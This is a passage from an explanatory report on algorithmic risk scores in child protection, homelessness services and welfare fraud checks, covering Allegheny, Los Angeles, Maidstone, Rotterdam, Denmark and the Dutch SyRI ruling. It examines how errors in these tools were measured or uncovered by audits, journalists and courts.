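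Still, the researchers in Douglas County had no part in developing the tool, and they found the least influence on decisions. The county, the timing of the score or the size of the study may explain this. An independent team could help show why by repeating the Colorado trial with hospital outcomes and a single method of combining them, chosen in advance.

### Agencies with less time

The trial teams had time to discuss each report, which many child protection agencies lack. A decision took about 20 minutes on average, or an hour and 40 minutes of staff time with five people in the room. Children benefited most from the tool in cases that the team discussed for at least 15 minutes. Those discussions may have been longer because the cases were difficult, but an agency that doesn't have time for them may not get the same benefit.

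During the trial, some reports on busy days went to an overflow group whose members did not consult the tool. Grimon and Mills excluded these 544 children from the analysis. That was reasonable for a study of the tool's effects, but it means the results describe the county's normal procedure and not its busiest days. In the western county with morning and afternoon meetings, teams had an hour for up to four reports, and on busy days a supervisor decided the remaining ones alone.

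Results from teams may not apply to a supervisor working alone, or to Allegheny, where one screener makes a recommendation and a supervisor reviews it. A team can catch one member's misreading of a score, and its members together are likely to know more about the family. Grimon and Mills found that some gains in equality were larger with bigger teams, but they found no clear difference in overall harm. The county had also not assigned team sizes at random.

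Eiermann and colleagues list understaffed and underfunded agencies among the settings that researchers still need to study, particularly where managers encourage staff to defer to the score. A hurried screener could ignore the tool, as the overflow group did, or follow the score without question. Screeners are more likely to follow it where an override takes a supervisor's time as well as their own. In an office with a long queue, a rule like Allegheny's could lead staff to investigate nearly every high-scoring family because nobody has time to make the case for an override.

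## Homelessness scores: when a high score brings help

A high score from Allegheny County's child welfare tool can lead to an investigation of a family. The county also scores homeless people, and a high score moves them up the waiting list for housing. Both tools use records such as jail stays and past contact with child welfare services, but their mistakes hurt different people.

When an authority responds to a high score with checks or an investigation, false positives do most of the visible harm, but a claimant who has to find original payslips at least knows that something has happened. If the authority instead uses scores to ration too few homes or too little money, serving the highest scorers first, an error usually harms someone whose score is too low, and that person may never learn of it. A man who is 300th on a waiting list can't tell that a better tool would have put him 30th,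 so he doesn't know he has a reason to appeal.

Rationing also means that raising one person's score can leave someone else without a home. Suppose a county has 400 homes for 1,000 people. If a caseworker gets someone moved from 500th place to 100th, the person who was 400th no longer gets a home. Clearing an honest claimant of suspicion usually does not harm other claimants.

### A questionnaire that adds up points

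American localities that want federal money for homelessness services must assess applicants with a standard tool and give priority to the most vulnerable. The most common tool has been the VI-SPDAT (Vulnerability Index – Service Prioritization Decision Assistance Tool). It has 34 mostly yes-or-no questions about housing history, personal risks, daily functioning and health, according to *Robust Active Preference Elicitation* (2020). *Learning Optimal and Fair Policies for Online Allocation of Scarce Societal Resources* (2023) explains that an answer that suggests vulnerability, such as sleeping outdoors, adds one point. Totals run from 0 to 17.

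The VI-SPDAT is a points questionnaire in which every scoring answer counts the same, even if one is a much stronger sign of danger than another. A trained model would instead use past cases to work out how much each answer should count. The advantage of the questionnaire is that staff can see exactly which answers produced a score.

Los Angeles used to rank homeless people by score and offer scarce housing to those with the highest scores first. A caseworker and the person matching clients to housing could formally decide at a case conference that a score did not represent someone's true vulnerability.

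Research cited in *Algorithm-Assisted Decision Making and Racial Disparities in Housing* (Cheng, Drayton and colleagues, 2024) found the questionnaire poorly validated and racially biased. Allegheny County's own analysis in 2018 found that scores did not significantly predict who would return to homeless services. The interview took 45 minutes and included questions about drug use, risky behaviour and mental health diagnoses. Former clients worried that it could retraumatise people.

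One problem is that the score depends on how the interview goes. Cheng and colleagues summarise earlier interviews showing that it varied with how much clients trusted the caseworker, their mood and how well the interviewer prompted them. Someone who has learned not to tell officials about drug use will look less vulnerable than someone who talks about it freely.

In Allegheny, Black clients averaged 7.5 points and white clients 8.4. Staff served Black and white clients with the same score at about the same rate, so the lower scores helped make Black clients less likely to be served overall. The difference in averages does not by itself prove bias, because white clients in these data had higher rates of chronic homelessness and disability. But when the researchers scored the same people from county records instead, Black clients averaged slightly higher than white clients.

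By December 2020 the questionnaire's maintainers had announced that they would phase it out. According to *Toward AI Matching Policies in Homeless Services* (2025), the Los Angeles homeless services authority adopted a revised version and now uses the score to decide who is eligible instead of ranking people by it. If the cut-off were eight points, clients who scored 9 and 12 would be treated the same, which is sensible if small differences in score mean little. However, a client who scored 7 because they withheld one answer would not be eligible at all.

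### The Allegheny Housing Assessment

Allegheny replaced the questionnaire in August 2020 with the Allegheny Housing Assessment, which scores people from records the county already holds. Three trained models each estimate the chance of one event in the next 12 months:

- a stay in jail
- a hospital admission for mental health or addiction, paid for by Medicaid (public health insurance for people on low incomes)
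- four or more emergency room visits paid for by Medicaid

Each model gives a score from 1 to 20. The software groups the three scores into bands, adds them up and converts the total to a final score from 1 to 10, in which each point represents a tenth of the people the developers ranked.

The county wanted to house the people homelessness would harm most, and these events are serious, fairly common among homeless people and already in its databases. But they are proxies for that harm, and all three involve an institution. Unreported assaults and untreated illnesses don't count. A person without Medicaid could go to the emergency room every week without those visits counting towards the outcome the model predicts.

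New arrivals may have no records for the models to use. The county therefore kept a fallback questionnaire, called Alt-AHA, made from the VI-SPDAT questions that best predicted the same three events. Staff must use it if a person's county ID is less than 90 days old, or if they moved to the county recently, have not lived there consistently, or are fleeing domestic violence. Staff can also use it in other cases, but must always record why. The higher of the two scores counts.

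Cheng and colleagues compared 6,542 assessments of single adults from before and after the change. In the table, "served" means a housing programme enrolled the person, who might still be waiting for a home.

| | Black clients | White clients |
|---|---:|---:|
| Served, before the change | 14.5% | 17.6% |
| Served, after the change | 19.5% | 23.3% |
| Took the fallback questionnaire | 11.8% | 24.5% |
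| Served, among those who took it | 15.4% | 30.0% |

After the change, people with higher scores on the new tool became more likely to get a place, so the tool influenced who got help. But the racial gap did not shrink. Among clients whom staff scored from records alone, Black and white people got places at similar rates. The gap came mainly from the fallback questionnaire, which white clients were twice as likely to take because the county had less data on them.

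Some of the remaining difference reflects rules that give priority to chronically homeless people and veterans. After the researchers adjusted for such factors, the racial gap among people who took the fallback was no longer statistically significant, though only 399 people took it. The pandemic, which began months before the switch, may also have affected the results. Rhema Vaithianathan, whose centre built the tool, co-wrote the study.

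### What workers and homeless people said about it

Kuo, Jones and colleagues (2023), in *Understanding Frontline Workers' and Unhoused Individuals' Perspectives on AI*, interviewed 21 people about a county housing tool. Four were county outreach workers, five worked for non-profit services, and 12 were or had been homeless. The researchers gave the tool a pseudonym, but their description of it matches Allegheny's. They used comic strips to explain each design choice, so that people could criticise the tool without a background in statistics or strong reading skills.

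Several participants suspected that the county had chosen its three events because they are expensive. One service provider thought the tool measured "more financial cost to systems that have power" than harm to people. Others doubted what the events meant, since someone may go to an emergency room to get out of the cold, and a person who stops going every week may have moved into a tent and become sicker. Another provider thought a 25-year-old woman who was alone and new to the street was in more danger than a man with years of experience there, but would score "like a zero or one".

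A few participants rejected the ranking itself and wanted the county to build more housing. Participants also disagreed about race. One provider asked how a tool could be fair if it ignored race, while a homeless Black participant argued that race should make no difference.

Twenty-one interviews can't show how often the tool is wrong. The researchers also found their homeless participants through county workers and service providers, so they probably reached few people who avoid services altogether. The interviews are more useful for showing how a particular error can happen. One man said he went to hospital in severe pain and left untreated after staff searched him three times. Avoiding the hospital would lower his risk score.

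Two invented people, Paul and Ellen, show how this works. Paul went to the emergency room six times last year, had one psychiatric admission and spent a week in jail. Ellen hears voices and sleeps in an abandoned house. She last saw a doctor four years ago and has kept away from hospitals since guards searched her. Suppose neither gets housing and both become much sicker over the next year.

| | Paul | Ellen |
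|---|---|---|
| Score from records | 9 | 2 |
| What happens in the next year | Gets sicker, returns to the emergency room five times | Gets sicker, stays away |
| Event in the county's data | Yes | No |
| How a test of the model counts the score | Correct | Correct |

Ellen's low score looks like a success, and scoring another hundred people like her might even improve the county's measured accuracy. The fallback questionnaire is not compulsory for her because she passes the data-quality check, which measures how long her county ID has existed, not how much information is attached to it. The ID was created when she visited four years ago.

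A worker who has seen where Ellen sleeps could choose to run the fallback anyway. Ellen might score 8 if she talks about the voices, and that score would count, but she might score 4 if she does not think of herself as ill or does not want to tell a stranger. The county could look for people like her by sending outreach workers to visit a random sample of low scorers and comparing what they find with the scores. It could also treat a sudden drop in hospital visits as a possible warning sign, although some people stop going because they have recovered or moved away.

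### Second assessments and coached answers

The fallback gives staff an official way to depart from the score. Like the British rule on risk bands, Allegheny's rule that the higher score counts works in only one direction, but here that direction helps the client. In rare cases, workers can also request priority for someone when they think neither score is right.

In practice, the county workers who spoke to Kuo and colleagues felt discouraged from doing either. One said of the fallback, "we're really not supposed to do that". The same worker said they had to push hard for a man with schizophrenia who had lived in abandoned houses for two years and scored three. Workers had information the tool lacked, but they didn't know how it calculated its scores, and their supervisor had passed on the developers' advice not to ask "what's in the sausage".

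The county has a reason to limit second assessments, because a second score gives a client another chance at a high one. If the two scores were unrelated and each was equally likely to be any number from 1 to 10, a client would have a 30% chance of getting at least 8 with one score and a 51% chance with two. Cheng and colleagues found almost no correlation between the two scores among people who had both. The extra chance is less worrying for newcomers, whose first score contains little information anyway. But if one caseworker ran the fallback for every client and another followed the rules, the first worker's clients would move up the list and the second's would move down.

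Workers can also raise a score unofficially by changing answers on the questionnaire. Each scoring answer adds one point, so changing two "no" answers to "yes" can move a client from 7 to 9. It is unclear how often staff do this, but clients can certainly do it themselves. One formerly homeless participant told Kuo and colleagues, "I'm a really good test taker. That's how I got in."

Whether this is oversight depends on what the worker changes. Suppose a client says no when asked about mental health problems. The worker then asks whether anything has made it hard to sleep or keep a tenancy, and the client describes hearing voices. The worker has done what a skilled interviewer should do and got a truer answer. If the worker instead hints that "yes" would help, and the client says yes, the score goes up without anyone learning more about the client.

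A worker might still feel justified in coaching a client who is in obvious danger, especially if the official routes are slow or managers discourage them. The lie may put the right person first, but it hides the tool's mistake because the file then contains an answer that fits the score. Anyone who later uses those answers to choose questions for a new tool, as Allegheny did with the VI-SPDAT, will be relying partly on false information. Coaching also helps clients with sympathetic and experienced workers, and the people they overtake don't know it happened. A written override avoids all of these problems except the last, and a supervisor who reads all the overrides can at least compare one client's claim with another's.

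So coaching answers is evasion even when the worker's judgement is right. But if it is common, the authority should suspect that its official route for disagreement is too narrow, and punishing staff would not fix that.

### Los Angeles County's prevention unit

Prevention tools are meant to identify people at risk of homelessness while they still have a home. Los Angeles County launched its Homelessness Prevention Unit in 2021 with a model from the California Policy Lab, a research institute at the University of California. The model scores people using county records of emergency room visits, psychiatric admissions, food assistance, arrests and other matters. The unit contacts people with high scores without waiting for them to ask for help. Case managers with small caseloads help them with healthcare, jobs and essentials such as appliances. Financial assistance averages $6,469 across all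 households, according to Los Angeles County (2025).

The lab's director told LAist, a Los Angeles news outlet, that the model finds people with about a one-in-four chance of becoming homeless. About three-quarters of the people it selects would therefore have kept their homes without help. They still get help with their bills, so a false positive mainly harms whoever could have used the money instead.

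The director also said that 90% of participants complete the programme and are still housed. The programme's effect is smaller than this suggests, because about 75% of people with a one-in-four risk would stay housed without the programme. The model's prediction also covers 18 months, which may be longer than people spend in the programme.

Comparing participants with similar people who did not take part is more informative. California Policy Lab's *HPU Early Outcomes Report* (2025) linked enrolment in the pilot to better housing and homelessness outcomes. Wave Publication's *Los Angeles homelessness prevention program shows mixed results in early study* reports that the researchers compared 335 people who enrolled between May 2022 and February 2023 with 1,285 who were eligible but did not enrol. Those who enrolled were 71% less likely to enter a shelter.

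The researchers did not choose the two groups at random, which could greatly affect the comparison. A person who answers the phone, trusts the caller and completes the paperwork probably has a more stable life than someone whose number no longer works. Some people may not have enrolled because they were already losing their homes.

The size of the true effect also determines whether the programme is good value. If the 71% reduction applied to a one-in-four risk of homelessness, the programme would prevent about 18 cases for every 100 people, at roughly $36,000 in financial assistance per case prevented. If the true effect were half as large, that figure would be about $73,000. Neither figure includes staff costs.

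A randomised trial should give a better answer by testing whether referral to the unit reduces homelessness (California Policy Lab, *Evaluation of LA County Homelessness Prevention Unit*). The county expects results in 2027. Recent research already gives some reason for optimism about the help itself, finding that temporary financial assistance for at-risk households reduces entries into homelessness (Klingmann and Gross, 2026, *Serving Highest Needs*).

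### OneView in Maidstone

Xantura, the company behind Hackney's child-protection system, sells English councils a data platform called OneView that can also predict homelessness. Maidstone, in Kent, was one of the first to try it. The system combined records from 15 council services and outside agencies, including council tax, Housing Benefit and rent arrears at a local housing association. When a household's risk passed an agreed threshold, the housing team got an alert, and an officer could call to offer help with debts, benefits or a dispute at home.

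Early contact could make a real difference. Maidstone Borough Council's *Using data to identify households at risk of homelessness*, a slide presentation, says that 45% of people who came to the council for help were already homeless that day. The council had too few staff to follow up every alert, and it used the alerts that nobody followed up as a comparison group. The slides give these figures for January 2021 to November 2022, leaving out four duplicate alerts:

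| Response to the alert | Alerts | Became homeless |
|---|---:|---:|
| Officer acted, household engaged | 135 | 2 |
| Officer acted, household did not engage | 59 | Not stated |
| Nobody acted | 370 | 282 (76%) |

The council's reported success rate of 98% counts only households that engaged, and a fairer comparison would include the 59 that did not. Even if all 59 had become homeless, 31% of the households the officer tried to help would have become homeless, far below 76%. Leaving them out therefore can't explain the whole difference, but the officer's choice of alerts might. The council does not explain how the officer chose, and it would be natural to start with households that had a working phone number or an unclaimed benefit.

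The figures also vary between accounts. *Homelessness prevention by Maidstone Borough Council and xantura*, published by the British homelessness charity Crisis, gives 650 alerts for the first year, more than the slides give for almost two years. It reports that 40% of the households the officer could not contact later came to the council as homeless and another 30% as threatened with homelessness. The slides' 76% may therefore include people who had not yet lost their homes.

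Xantura's *Reducing Homelessness in Maidstone Case Study* goes further and credits the project with a 40% reduction in homelessness. The slides do not support such a large effect for the period they cover. In the slides, the 282 households nobody contacted made up 44% of everyone who became homeless, which implies a total of about 640. If the 135 households that engaged would otherwise have become homeless at the 76% rate, the help prevented about 100 cases and reduced the total by around 14%. The 40% may refer to an earlier period, but a fall during the pandemic would be weak evidence that the software worked, because the government restricted evictions until the end of May 2021.

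The 44% figure also means that more than half of the people who became homeless did not have an alert that nobody followed up. Nearly all of them must have had no alert that the council acted on successfully, because their scores were too low to get a call.

### The English trial

Four councils (Barking and Dagenham, Newham, Stockport and Test Valley) have since taken part in a randomised trial of Xantura's model. The Centre for Homelessness Impact's *How a predictive model can help end homelessness* (2025) describes the plan. The model lists about 500 people in each area who may become homeless within nine months. The research firm Verian randomly splits each list in half, and council officers call one half to offer support. People in the other half can still ask the council for help in the usual way.

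This removes the main weakness of the Maidstone comparison, since the officer no longer decides whom to call. However, everyone in the trial has a high score, so the results can show whether calling these people prevents homelessness but not whether the model finds better candidates than an experienced housing officer or a simple list of tenants in arrears would. The Los Angeles trial has the same limit. Arundel (2025) suggests in *Can we predict and prevent homelessness?* that councils with less data might use simple if-then rules. A trial could test this by giving some areas the rules and others the model.

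According to a presentation by Arundel, the trial involved about 1,400 people, or 700 in each half. If Maidstone's 76% held elsewhere, more than 500 people in the comparison group would become homeless, and the trial would be very unlikely to miss a useful effect. If the true figure were 10%, calls that prevented a quarter of cases would lower it to 7.5%, and a trial of this size would probably miss that. The calls were also due to run for only three months. The model predicts homelessness up to nine months ahead, so if the evaluators stopped counting when the calls ended, they would miss many of the predicted cases.

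The trial's organisers first expected results in autumn 2025, then in 2026. In May of that year, Verian (2026) wrote about its evaluation in the past tense but gave no result. The government had already presented Maidstone as a case study in its national homelessness plan in December 2025, without waiting for the trial's results. Maidstone Borough Council welcomed the recognition and cited savings on temporary accommodation between June 2023 and January 2025, but did not say how large they were.

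## How errors came to light

A housing officer in Maidstone could find out what happened to the households on the alert list, but had no list of the households the model had missed. Most risk scores leave the same gap, because staff follow up only the flagged cases. Wrong flags are also easy to overlook. An officer who checks an honest claimant's bank statements closes the file with a note that nothing changed, and unless somebody counts those notes, the authority never learns how many of its checks were unnecessary.

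Software faults can also go unnoticed. Allegheny County confirmed to the Associated Press that its screening tool, which screeners used every working day, had sometimes shown them wrong scores for more than two years, according to Pulitzer Center's *An Algorithm That Screens for Child Neglect Raises Concerns* (2022).

### The cases nobody checks

Missed cases stay hidden because of the selective labels problem, which can recur each time developers train a new model on the results of the previous model's flags. Suppose the first model is good at detecting undeclared wages but poor at detecting undeclared partners. After a year the records contain 280 wage cases and 20 partner cases, so training on them would steer the second model further towards wage cases. Its flags may be right more often, and managers will see an improvement while a whole type of error goes undetected.

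A random sample of unflagged claims breaks this cycle. Suppose a benefit office has 10,000 claims, the model flags 1,000, and staff find that 300 of those are wrong. Precision is 30%, but the office cannot tell whether it has caught nearly all the wrong claims or only a tenth of them. It then picks 300 of the 9,000 unflagged claims at random, checks them as thoroughly as the flagged ones, and finds 15 errors. That is 5%, which suggests about 450 errors among all the unflagged claims, so

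recall = 300 / (300 + 450) = 40%.

The estimate is rough, because the true error rate among unflagged claims could plausibly be between 3% and 8%, which puts recall at about 29% to 53%. Even so, an office that believed it was catching nearly every error would learn that it was not. The sample would cost about £6,400 at the £21.43 that DWP paid councils for a full review. The office can also use the sample to train the next model, counting each sampled claim 30 times because it represents 30 unflagged ones.

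Rotterdam's random checks make it possible to estimate how many rule violations the city missed. The checks found a problem in 21% of cases. If that rate was typical, about 6,300 of the city's 30,000 welfare recipients had broken some rule, knowingly or not. If the model was 50% better than chance, its 1,000 yearly investigations would have found about 315 of them, or one in 20, compared with 210 if the city had picked 1,000 people at random. The rest would have been missed mainly because the city investigated so few people, not because of the model. Nobody could have estimated the number missed using only the flagged cases.

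Random sampling works less well when the harm is rare. If staff check 300 unflagged cases and find nothing, the true rate could still be as high as about 1%, or 90 cases in 9,000. Lowering that limit to 0.1% would take around 3,000 checks that all find nothing. A child protection agency can hardly investigate 3,000 families it has no reason to suspect. It can instead use an outcome that another institution records for every child, whether or not a caseworker visits. Grimon and Mills did this in Colorado, using hospital data to measure harm.

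Few authorities did either, so most of what the public knows about errors came from journalists, academics, auditors and courts. One exception was North Tyneside, which reviewed its own benefit checks and found that staff could not explain most of the high scores.

### How journalists obtained Rotterdam's model

Lighthouse sought the data used to train a model, the finished model and the code from the governments it contacted. It made more than 100 freedom of information requests in a dozen countries and pursued appeals in most of them, according to Lighthouse Reports (2023). It focused its investigation on Rotterdam largely because the city cooperated, though other cities were doing similar things.

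In *Suspicion Machines Methodology*, Braun, Constantaras and colleagues write that the material arrived in pieces over nearly two years. Each piece allowed a different test.

| Material | How Lighthouse got it | What it made possible |
|---|---|---|
| Training code, list of variables, performance evaluations, staff handbook | City's reply to the first request | Finding likely stand-ins for origin, the weak overall performance and a bias test that staff never ran |
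| Finished model | City agreed after months of negotiation | Changing one fact about a person and seeing how the score moved |
| Records of people in the training data | City sent them by accident | Comparing scores between real groups, and seeing how few young people the data included |
| Fraud or no-fraud labels | City refused | Would have shown whether the model was wrong more often about some groups |

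Rotterdam had refused to release the training data, citing privacy, and instead sent charts of each variable in a web file. The city accidentally left the underlying records in the code that drew the charts. The records contained no names, phone numbers or postcodes. The city said that the disclosure "should not have happened", reported it to its privacy officer and asked Lighthouse to delete the data. The journalists consulted privacy experts and lawyers, and decided to keep the records until they had published.

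Rotterdam deserves credit for handing over the model, which no other agency had done. Annemarie de Rotte, the city's director of income, said the city wanted to be open and to learn from what others found. Still, some of the most useful evidence that the model singled out migrants, mothers and young people depended on a clerical mistake. Lighthouse could test only the version in use in 2020 and 2021. The city retrained the model every year, and only about 70% of the variables matched those of 2017–18, so people investigated in the early years still can't be sure how the model treated them.

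Lighthouse Reports' *Inside a Fraud Prediction Algorithm* says that thousands of people in Rotterdam were investigated and hundreds lost their benefits. Feathers (2023), in *It Takes a Small Miracle to Learn Basic Facts About Government Algorithms*, writes that the city used the model to deny benefits to tens of thousands of people, which is too high because it had only about 30,000 recipients.

Other authorities disclosed much less. Global Voices' *If on welfare, better learn Dutch and be a man* reports that Dutch authorities cited privacy and intellectual property. In the United States, the Electronic Privacy Information Center asked agencies about Fraudcaster, a benefit fraud model from the company Pondera. Feathers reports that many never replied, although the law required them to. Some released contracts that required Pondera to deliver validation tests, but then resisted requests for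 the results, which some called confidential or proprietary.

Information requests worked better for a simpler tool. Lighthouse Reports' *Junk Science Underpins Fraud Scores* describes a fraud scorecard that the Netherlands phased out nationally in 2020. Through four months of requests, reporters obtained the scorecard and showed that a number of municipalities were still using software with the same scoring method. A scorecard fits in a spreadsheet, so one released document can reveal the whole calculation, but to examine a model with 500 decision trees, reporters need the working file and somebody who can run it.

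### A Danish model that ranked a teenager above a baby

Academics can test a model even when they cannot find out whether its predictions came true. In *Failing Our Youngest*, Hansen, Sinatra and Sekara (2024) audited a Danish decision-support tool for assessing the risk that a child is being mistreated and found that it was biased by age. NERDS's *Roberta Sinatra and Vedran Sekara talk at Rigsrevisionen* gives an example in which the tool rated a 16-year-old shoplifter at higher risk than a two-month-old baby whose parents were both struggling.

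In this kind of audit, the auditor compares descriptions of different children and checks whether their ranking makes sense. This avoids the selective labels problem because the auditor does not need to know which children later came to harm. A caseworker, who sees one report at a time, could easily miss the pattern.

The researchers' evidence does not by itself show what caused the bias. One possibility is that the model learned from past official decisions in which teenagers were more likely than babies to get a formal response. A hypothetical tool might give 6 points for being 16, 1 for shoplifting and 4 for having two parents in serious difficulty. A 16-year-old who shoplifted would then score 7 and a baby whose parents were both in serious difficulty would score 4, even though the parents' difficulties count for four times as many points as the theft. If the authority had often placed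 teenagers in care, that ranking might predict its future decisions well. It would still be a bad guide to which child needs a visit today, because a two-month-old cannot run away, call anyone or explain what is wrong.

One strange pair proves little by itself, because any model makes some absurd comparisons, and it can't be used to estimate an error rate. But an age bias affects every report about a young child, and a wrongly low score is most dangerous for young children. Hansen and colleagues advised against using such algorithms in child protection and local government at all. They also called for rigorous evaluation before any such tool goes into use and continual monitoring afterwards.

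How much an audit can find depends on access. Sekara, Thorsen and Sinatra (2023), in *Algorithmic Fairness*, explain that the form of an audit depends on whether the code is open, whether the training data are available, how much access the auditor has to the model, and how far development has got. The stage of development mattered in Denmark, where Ratner and Schrøder studied all four attempts to build models for child protection and found that none was ever fully implemented. An audit before full implementation can prevent harm, whereas Lighthouse published its findings about Rotterdam two years after the city had stopped using the model.

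### Rotterdam's auditors

Rotterdam's court of audit, which examines how the city carries out its policies, reviewed the welfare model before the journalists did. The auditors found that residents could not tell whether the algorithm had flagged them, and that some of the data could produce biased results. The city paused the model in 2021 after these findings, according to the Wired and Lighthouse article on the Rainforest Journalism Fund's website. Braun and colleagues add that the auditors gave fluency in Dutch as an example of a variable that could lead to unwanted discrimination.

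The city gave Lighthouse a slightly different explanation for the pause, saying that its own assessments had uncovered bias it could not remove. Both explanations may be true, since an external report can push officials to run tests they had put off or to act on results they already had.

Official auditors can normally demand the kind of material that journalists spent almost two years requesting. The auditors did not need the finished model to see that language skills could stand in for origin, but they would have had to run it to measure the size of the effect. According to Feathers, the public did not have a full picture of how the model worked until six years after its introduction in 2017. The auditors had made the main danger public about two years earlier, but by then the city had been using the model to investigate people for about four years.

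An audit office also has to choose between examining a welfare model and examining things like road contracts and school buildings. Some agencies never arranged any check for bias. France's social security agency confirmed to journalists that it had never audited its model for bias, according to Lighthouse Reports' *Amsterdam spent years trying to build an unbiased welfare fraud algorithm*.

### The SyRI judgment

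Dutch campaigners knew too little about System Risk Indication (SyRI) to prove that it made mistakes, so they challenged it in a different way. Municipalities and other public bodies could ask the national government to run SyRI on a chosen area. The system linked records from several agencies, including tax and benefit data, and compared them with a risk model. If a person's data matched the model, officials could issue a risk report to notify the participating bodies that the person might be worth investigating.

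Civil rights groups, a trade union federation and two writers sued the Dutch state over SyRI. On 5 February 2020, the District Court of The Hague ruled that the law behind it violated Article 8 of the European Convention on Human Rights, which protects private life. The court accepted that the state had a legitimate interest in fighting fraud and could use new technology to do so. But it held that the law did not strike a fair balance between that interest and people's privacy, mainly because nobody could check how SyRI worked.

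The state had kept the risk model and its indicators secret, and it did not give the court enough information to verify its description of them, including its claim that SyRI used a simple decision tree. The law did not require officials to tell people individually that SyRI had processed their data or that a risk report about them existed. The government had to announce each project in its official gazette, and people could ask whether the register contained a report about them, but few would have known to ask. The court doubted that anyone could defend themselves against a risk report under these conditions.

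The court also saw a risk of discrimination. Municipalities had used SyRI in what officials called problem districts, so people in poorer areas faced more scrutiny than people elsewhere. The court thought the system might link poverty or migrant background with fraud, and because of the secrecy around it, could not tell whether the safeguards were enough to prevent that.

The court asked whether the law made SyRI's errors discoverable, so the claimants did not have to prove that any risk report was wrong. If they had, the state could have won by withholding the evidence. Instead, the state's secrecy weakened its case. This is a sensible approach to a system that only its owner can inspect, but the case did not establish how often SyRI was wrong, and people who had been the subject of a risk report learned nothing new about their own cases.

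The ruling also applied only to SyRI's own legislation. Rotterdam kept using its separate welfare model until 2021.

### Why the people scored rarely found the errors

Claimants and parents seldom got the chance to spot mistakes in their scores, though they know things about their own lives that no auditor does. A Rotterdam resident who received a letter asking for bank statements could not tell whether a model, an anonymous tip or a random draw had prompted it. Even if the resident guessed correctly, the city did not explain what had raised the score. If the investigation found nothing, it ended. If it led to a cut in benefits, the resident could appeal against the cut. Such an appeal examines whether the person was entitled to the money, so even if the resident won, the model would still contain the fact that had caused the flag.

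People affected by Michigan's unemployment fraud system, MiDAS, had more information. The system accused people outright and denied benefits to tens of thousands of qualified applicants. Feathers gives its error rate as 93%. Some people sued after the state took their tax refunds, and their lawyers learned much of what they know about MiDAS from those lawsuits. A decision that takes money automatically is more harmful than a flag that starts a check, but its victims at least know what to challenge. Even so, one of the lawyers still did not know whether the state had ever disclosed the algorithm itself.

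In Allegheny County, families are not allowed to know their scores. Robin Frank, a lawyer who defends parents there, told AP that many people do not know the county uses the tool. A judge once demanded a family's score, and the county resisted, saying it did not want the number to influence the proceedings.

One of the county's reasons for this is that a score built from old records could prejudice a judge against parents whose current home is safe. Erin Dalton, who runs the county's human services department, also worries that parents who knew their scores might avoid services they need. She points out that cases that reach court have lawyers on both sides, a judge and actual evidence. Bruce Noel, who oversees the call screeners, was torn about sharing scores because the tool is complicated.

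The worry about prejudice is a good reason to keep the score from the judge unless the parents want to use it, but not to keep it from their lawyer, who could decide whether it helps them. Dalton's worry about services is harder to dismiss. But some versions of the tool counted the use of public treatment towards a family's score, so parents who seek help face that risk even when scores are secret, and secrecy prevents them from taking it into account. A court hearing also comes too late to correct a mistaken decision to investigate. Brian Chor, a child welfare researcher, told AP that the first contact with investigators is the most consequential point, because the chance of removal rises from there.

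Two counties in Colorado took the opposite view. Officials in Douglas County said they would share a score with any family that asked. Larimer County, which was testing a similar tool, planned to share scores if it adopted the tool, and a manager there called it "really unethical" not to share them. A family that sees its score can at least object if the score is based on somebody else's arrest record.

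### The Hackney case

Andrew and Lauren Hackney, a couple with disabilities who live near Pittsburgh, took their seven-month-old daughter to a paediatrician in October 2021 because she was refusing her bottle. A hospital treated her for dehydration and malnutrition. In November, someone told the state hotline that the parents had intellectual disabilities and did not seem to understand how often the baby needed to eat. A caseworker investigated, and the county took the baby into foster care within days.

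The couple sued in February 2024. *Intellectually disabled parents sue Allegheny County CYF for taking away their baby* (Ward, 2024) reports their claim that the county took their child because of their disabilities, ignored court orders and presented misleading testimony. They dispute basic facts in the county's file. For instance, the caseworker wrote that the baby was fed two or three times a day, but the family says it was six to nine. The defendants include the county, three caseworkers and three supervisors, according to WPXI's *Couple files lawsuit, alleges CYF took their daughter*. The county told WPXI that it does not comment on pending litigation.

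Neither news report mentions the risk score. ABA Journal's *Does artificial intelligence discriminate in child neglect case assessments?* recounts that the couple learned about the Allegheny tool while fighting to get their daughter back. Their lawyers say a caseworker told them, "The machine has labeled you as high-risk." The remark appears in a commentary by NCCPR (2026), which campaigns against what it sees as needless removals of children. If the quote is accurate, it is hard to reconcile with the county's statement that investigators never see the score, though the caseworker might have heard about the score from a colleague or been referring to something else.

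NCCPR reported in April 2026, citing WPXI, that a federal judge had refused to dismiss the Hackneys' suit. A judge at that stage normally asks whether the allegations would support a legal claim if they were true, so the ruling does not establish that the county discriminated or that the tool played any part. When a suit survives dismissal, the plaintiffs' lawyers can usually demand documents and question witnesses under oath, which could reveal what the score was, which records produced it and who saw it.

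The audit described earlier found that records of mental health treatment could raise a family's score, so a tool of this kind could plausibly rate some disabled parents too high. But the Hackneys' main disabilities are intellectual or the result of a stroke, and the tool may not have had any record of them. People had also written their own concerns about the parents' disabilities in the hotline report and the county's application for emergency custody, so the county might have removed the baby whatever the score was.

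The US Department of Justice also looked into the case and others in which the tool had allegedly discriminated against disabled people. NCCPR, citing AP, dates the inquiry to the Biden administration. In April 2026, NCCPR did not know whether it was still going on, but doubted it.

### What a public register would have revealed

Hannah Bloch-Wehba, a law professor who studies secrecy in government algorithms, told Feathers that the big question is how to find out about a harmful system before it is too late. The most common official answer is a public register, where authorities describe each algorithm's purpose, data and safeguards.

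Amsterdam's entry for Smart Check in the Dutch Algorithm Register lists the kinds of data the model used, such as assets, income and housing situation, explains which member of staff did what after a flag, and links to a privacy assessment. A resident could have learned from it that the model existed and asked sensible questions about it. But the entry gives no error rates, and it was not kept up to date. In September 2025, two years after the pilot ended and long after the city had abandoned the model, it still stated that the city would decide at the end of the pilot whether the new method was better.

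An entry like this would have helped in Rotterdam if it had listed every variable. Anyone could then have seen the 20 or so that concerned language, years before Lighthouse did. But the entry might also have misled readers, because the city could truthfully have written that its code included a test for bias. To show that nobody had used the test, the entry would have needed to include when staff last ran it and what they found.

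A register would have been less likely to expose the problem with the Danish tool. It might have listed age among the variables, which would have seemed reasonable because babies and teenagers face different dangers. Only someone who ran the model would have found that it gave teenagers higher risk scores than babies. A general description would also have been of little use to the Hackneys. Allegheny County has published far more about its tool than most registers require, but parents there still cannot see their own scores.

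Records under Britain's Algorithmic Transparency Recording Standard, which the government introduced in 2021, should include more technical detail, including how well a model performs. The government made the standard compulsory for central departments in 2024 but left it optional for councils. DWP therefore has to consider publishing a record for a model like the one that selects Housing Benefit claims for review, while a council that buys risk-based verification software does not. A compulsory register for councils would at least have shown how many of them used risk scores, which campaigners and journalists could only estimate from thousands of information requests.

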